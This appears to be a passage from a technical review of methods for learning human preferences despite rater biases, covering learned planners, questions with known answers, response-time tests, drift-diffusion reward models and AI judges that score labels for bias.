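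The first algorithm assumes that the rewards are known for some tasks. It trains a neural network on those tasks to reproduce the person's behaviour from the map and the rewards. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards for the other tasks until the network's output matches what the person did.

The second algorithm has no known rewards, but assumes the person is close to a perfect planner. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The initial training makes the algorithm less likely to arrive at the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it.

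Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly and others had one of five biases, such as myopia or overconfidence, and each type came with and without random errors. Every run used 8,000 tasks, and the first algorithm knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the share of the possible reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

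| How the planner was obtained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed to make only random errors | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Learned without known rewards or a starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last version predicted behaviour well, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. Accurate predictions of people's choices are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what they want.

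Learning the planner also lowered scores, because the network planned only approximately. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the two algorithms scored about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. However, the exact calculation assumed a perfect planner, and it averaged only 71.9% over all the simulated people because it did very badly with some who made random errors.

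### Questions with known answers

The equivalent for raters is a comparison in which one answer is known to be correct. Suppose raters have to pick the more accurate answer, and researchers randomly vary which answer sounds confident. Let a be the effect of being correct on an answer's log-odds of winning, and h the effect of sounding confident. The correct answer wins with log-odds of a + h when it sounds confident, and a − h when the wrong answer sounds confident.

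If the correct answer wins 88% of the time in the first case (log-odds of 2.0) and 62% in the second (0.5), then a is 1.25 and h is 0.75. With 500 labels of each kind, the margin of error for h is about 0.16. The researchers can call h a bias without guessing the raters' tastes, because they asked the raters only about accuracy and know which answer is accurate.

Researchers can then subtract the bias, h, from the log-odds in comparisons where nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a confident essay beats a hesitant one 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If h is 0.75, subtracting it leaves −0.34, so without the bias the confident essay would win only 41% of the time.

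The bias may be different for essays. If confidence adds only 0.3 there, the confident essay is still the better one and the correction has reversed the ranking. The effect could also be larger, since raters who can't check facts may rely more on tone. Or readers may enjoy a confident essay, in which case part of the effect isn't a bias.

Shah and colleagues depend on the same assumption when they apply one planner to many tasks. They call it "very strong", because people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. Researchers can partly test this assumption by estimating h separately for questions about medicine, history and arithmetic. If the estimates are similar, it's more plausible that h is similar for essays too. If they range from 0.2 to 1.5, no single correction will work.

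Known answers also cost money, because experts have to establish them. Raters who recognise a test question may answer it more carefully than usual, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

### What a fast choice can reveal

People tend to decide faster when they see a larger difference between two options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to replace an assumption that choice models usually need.

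One model of choice assumes that the difference a person feels between x and y varies from one occasion to the next, around an average equal to the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y). The person picks whichever option feels better at the time. Suppose x feels better by 1 on 60% of occasions, and y feels better by 2 on the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so y has the higher utility although x wins more often. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out by assuming that the variation is symmetrical. Without some assumption about the variation, a win rate doesn't show which option has the higher utility.

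Response times help because y's wins in this example come from larger felt differences, so they should be faster. Let p be x's win rate, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x's and y's wins that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if

$$p\,F_x(t)\ \ge\ (1-p)\,F_y(t)\qquad\text{for every time } t.$$

The test requires that x won at least as often as y within every time limit. In the example, the earliest choices all go to y, so the test is inconclusive and the analyst avoids wrongly ranking x first. If x's 60 wins and y's 40 had the same distribution of response times, x would lead at every time limit. The analyst could then rank x first without knowing the shape of the variation or exactly how response time depends on the felt difference.

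Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, adapted the test to groups in which each person answers once. They checked it on questions with known answers by asking 1,102 people in the UK which of two lines was longer. When the lengths differed by 2%, 49% of people were right and the test found no preference. When the lengths differed by 4% or more, the test identified the longer line.

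But the response-time test assumes that the variation around a person's utilities averages out to zero, and a shared bias doesn't. The same survey included Tversky and Kahneman's choice between two programmes against a disease. Among people who read about deaths, 76% chose the uncertain programme, compared with 26% of those who read about lives saved. The test treated both framed choices as real preferences, finding a clear preference for the uncertain programme in the first group and for the certain one in the second.

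The response-time test may be more useful for biases that distort the pattern of variation. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also asked 1,202 people 22 political questions. On seven of them, the percentages differed between groups, but the test didn't confirm the difference. For example, 36% of women and 25% of men supported gender quotas. They suspect that some people gave the socially acceptable answer in such cases.

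This is weak evidence of bias, because the test can be inconclusive even when a difference is real. On gender quotas, the test did confirm the difference once the fastest 12% of answers were excluded.

### Response times in reward learning

Response times can also help to tell a careful rater who sees a small difference from a sloppy rater who sees a large one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) separates the two with a drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. The rater gathers noisy evidence at an average rate equal to the utility difference d, and chooses when the total in favour of either option reaches a threshold a. If choosing x counts as +1 and choosing y as −1, then

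$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2ad \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}=\frac{d}{a}.$$

The first equation is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. The second provides the extra information needed to find a and d separately.

Suppose Ana and Ben both choose x 70% of the time, but Ben takes four times as long to decide. Their choices give the same value for ad, the threshold a multiplied by the utility difference d, but Ben's d/a is a quarter of Ana's because he takes longer. If their evidence is equally noisy, Ben's threshold is therefore twice as high as Ana's and his utility difference is half as large.

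Decision times add the most information when a preference is strong. If an option nearly always wins, the labels alone hardly show how much better it is. According to the paper's formulas, a label with a decision time carries at least 3 times as much information about the strength of the preference as a label alone when the win rate is 95%, and at least 11 times as much when it is 99%. At 50%, the time adds almost nothing. In simulated choices from the model, fitted to people in three existing datasets, using decision times led to fewer errors in finding each simulated person's favourite option.

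Several later papers apply the same model to training AI systems. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses it to train reward models and assumes that all raters share one reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and estimates the average utility difference among anonymous raters who disagree. In the earlier example of three summaries, faster choices would indicate that one group cared much more than the others. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new rater from examples in the prompt. It proves that these models can't adapt correctly to every new rater from labels alone, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

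Using response times to compare strengths of preference between people also assumes that the same speed indicates roughly the same strength for everyone. A rater who reads slowly or stops to answer the phone will seem to have weaker preferences. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* says that response times may be unreliable among crowd workers, whose attention varies, and suggests tracking their eyes to filter out bad data.

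Response times are harder to use with chatbot answers, because a rater may spend a minute reading and two seconds deciding. The model needs the decision time, but a website usually records only the total. Still, response times take almost no effort to collect, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani point out that standard survey software often records them already.

### When a bias makes raters faster

All these methods can go wrong if the bias itself saves time. Suppose two answers are equally good. On 40% of occasions, a rater picks the longer one at a glance, which takes 0.1 units of time. On the other 60%, the rater compares them properly, which takes 1 unit on average, and is equally likely to pick either.

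The longer answer then wins 70% of the time. With a threshold of 1, the labels alone imply that it is better by 0.42. Using response times raises the estimate to 0.63, which is the average choice (0.4) divided by the average time (0.64). The true difference is zero, so this increases the error by half. The test by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also fails, because the longer answer leads at every time limit.

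Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive habits can affect speed independently of utility. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani exclude answers given in under a second and the fastest 5%. In the example, excluding all the quick glances would remove the bias. But a rater may also choose quickly because one answer is obviously better, and excluding those choices would discard good evidence.

Questions with known answers could show which explanation is right. Errors usually take longer than correct choices. If a group's fastest choices are wrong more often than its slower ones, the raters are probably using a shortcut, and the analyst shouldn't read their speed as a sign of strong preference.

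### Asking a second judge

Horter and colleagues had an AI model judge whether each choice looked biased. One of their examples is the Linda problem, which describes a bright, outspoken woman who protested against nuclear power as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An AI judge that detects this mistake can mark down the labels that contain it.

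Let D be the judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The consistency parameter for that label is then

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. For their main dataset, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the formula works almost like an on-off switch.

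This β, unlike an ordinary one, depends on which answer the rater chose, so it can change which answer the model is trained to prefer. If three raters fall for the bias and one doesn't, training can give the three almost no weight and fit the model to the one rater's choice. In a test on a smaller dataset, scoring the chosen answer led to 54.6% correct answers. Scoring only whether the situation invited a bias led to 9.4%, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed β.

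The main dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question offered an unbiased answer, which counted as correct, and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the human labels, usually with three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the result on new questions:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
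|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of these questions correctly. It lost nearly all of that ability when trained on mostly biased labels with a fixed β, but improved when trained on the same labels using the judge's scores. Other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1.

Horter and colleagues' claim that the system learned this without "privileged information about the bias" is hard to accept. The labels favoured the wrong answer three to one, and nothing in them marked it as wrong. That information came from the judge's own training. Horter and colleagues also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias, and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to misidentify the biased answer. They chose k and θ using further questions with known answers.

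The results for individual biases support this reading. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, which is close to chance, the share was at most 1 point higher.

Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's verdicts alone, so their comparisons don't show what the human labels contribute. Real raters would presumably be right more often than these simulated ones, and they know things about their own tastes that a judge doesn't. But where taste matters most, there is usually no correct answer to calibrate the judge against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

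### The judge's own biases

AI judges also have biases, which don't always match people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 decisions from the benchmark behind Horter and colleagues' main dataset. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number. The score is the shift in a model's answer between versions, as a share of the answer scale, and is positive if the answer shifts in the direction expected of people.

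Anchoring scored +0.163, so an irrelevant number pulled the models' answers towards it, as it does with people. Framing scored −0.336, a shift of a third of the scale in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to persist with a failing plan also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five decisions per bias, those three reversals could be due to the choice of decisions. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably reduce any of the biases.

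This is a serious problem for using AI models as stand-ins for human raters. Suppose a frame adds 0.4 to the log-odds of people choosing an answer but subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of AI models choosing it. If a researcher measured the effect on the models and subtracted it from the human data, they would be subtracting −0.4, which would double the bias to 0.8. Reversing the sign would not be a safe fix, because in Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, AI models followed the authorship labels in the same direction as people, only more strongly.

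The implications for judges are less clear, because a model can show a bias in its own choices and still detect it in someone else's. When Horter and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 as the judge on their smaller dataset, it identified the biased answer more than 93% of the time for each of eight biases, including anchoring. Their main judge, a much smaller model, performed close to chance on some biases. Developers therefore need to test a judge on each bias separately, using comparisons where they already know which answer is biased.
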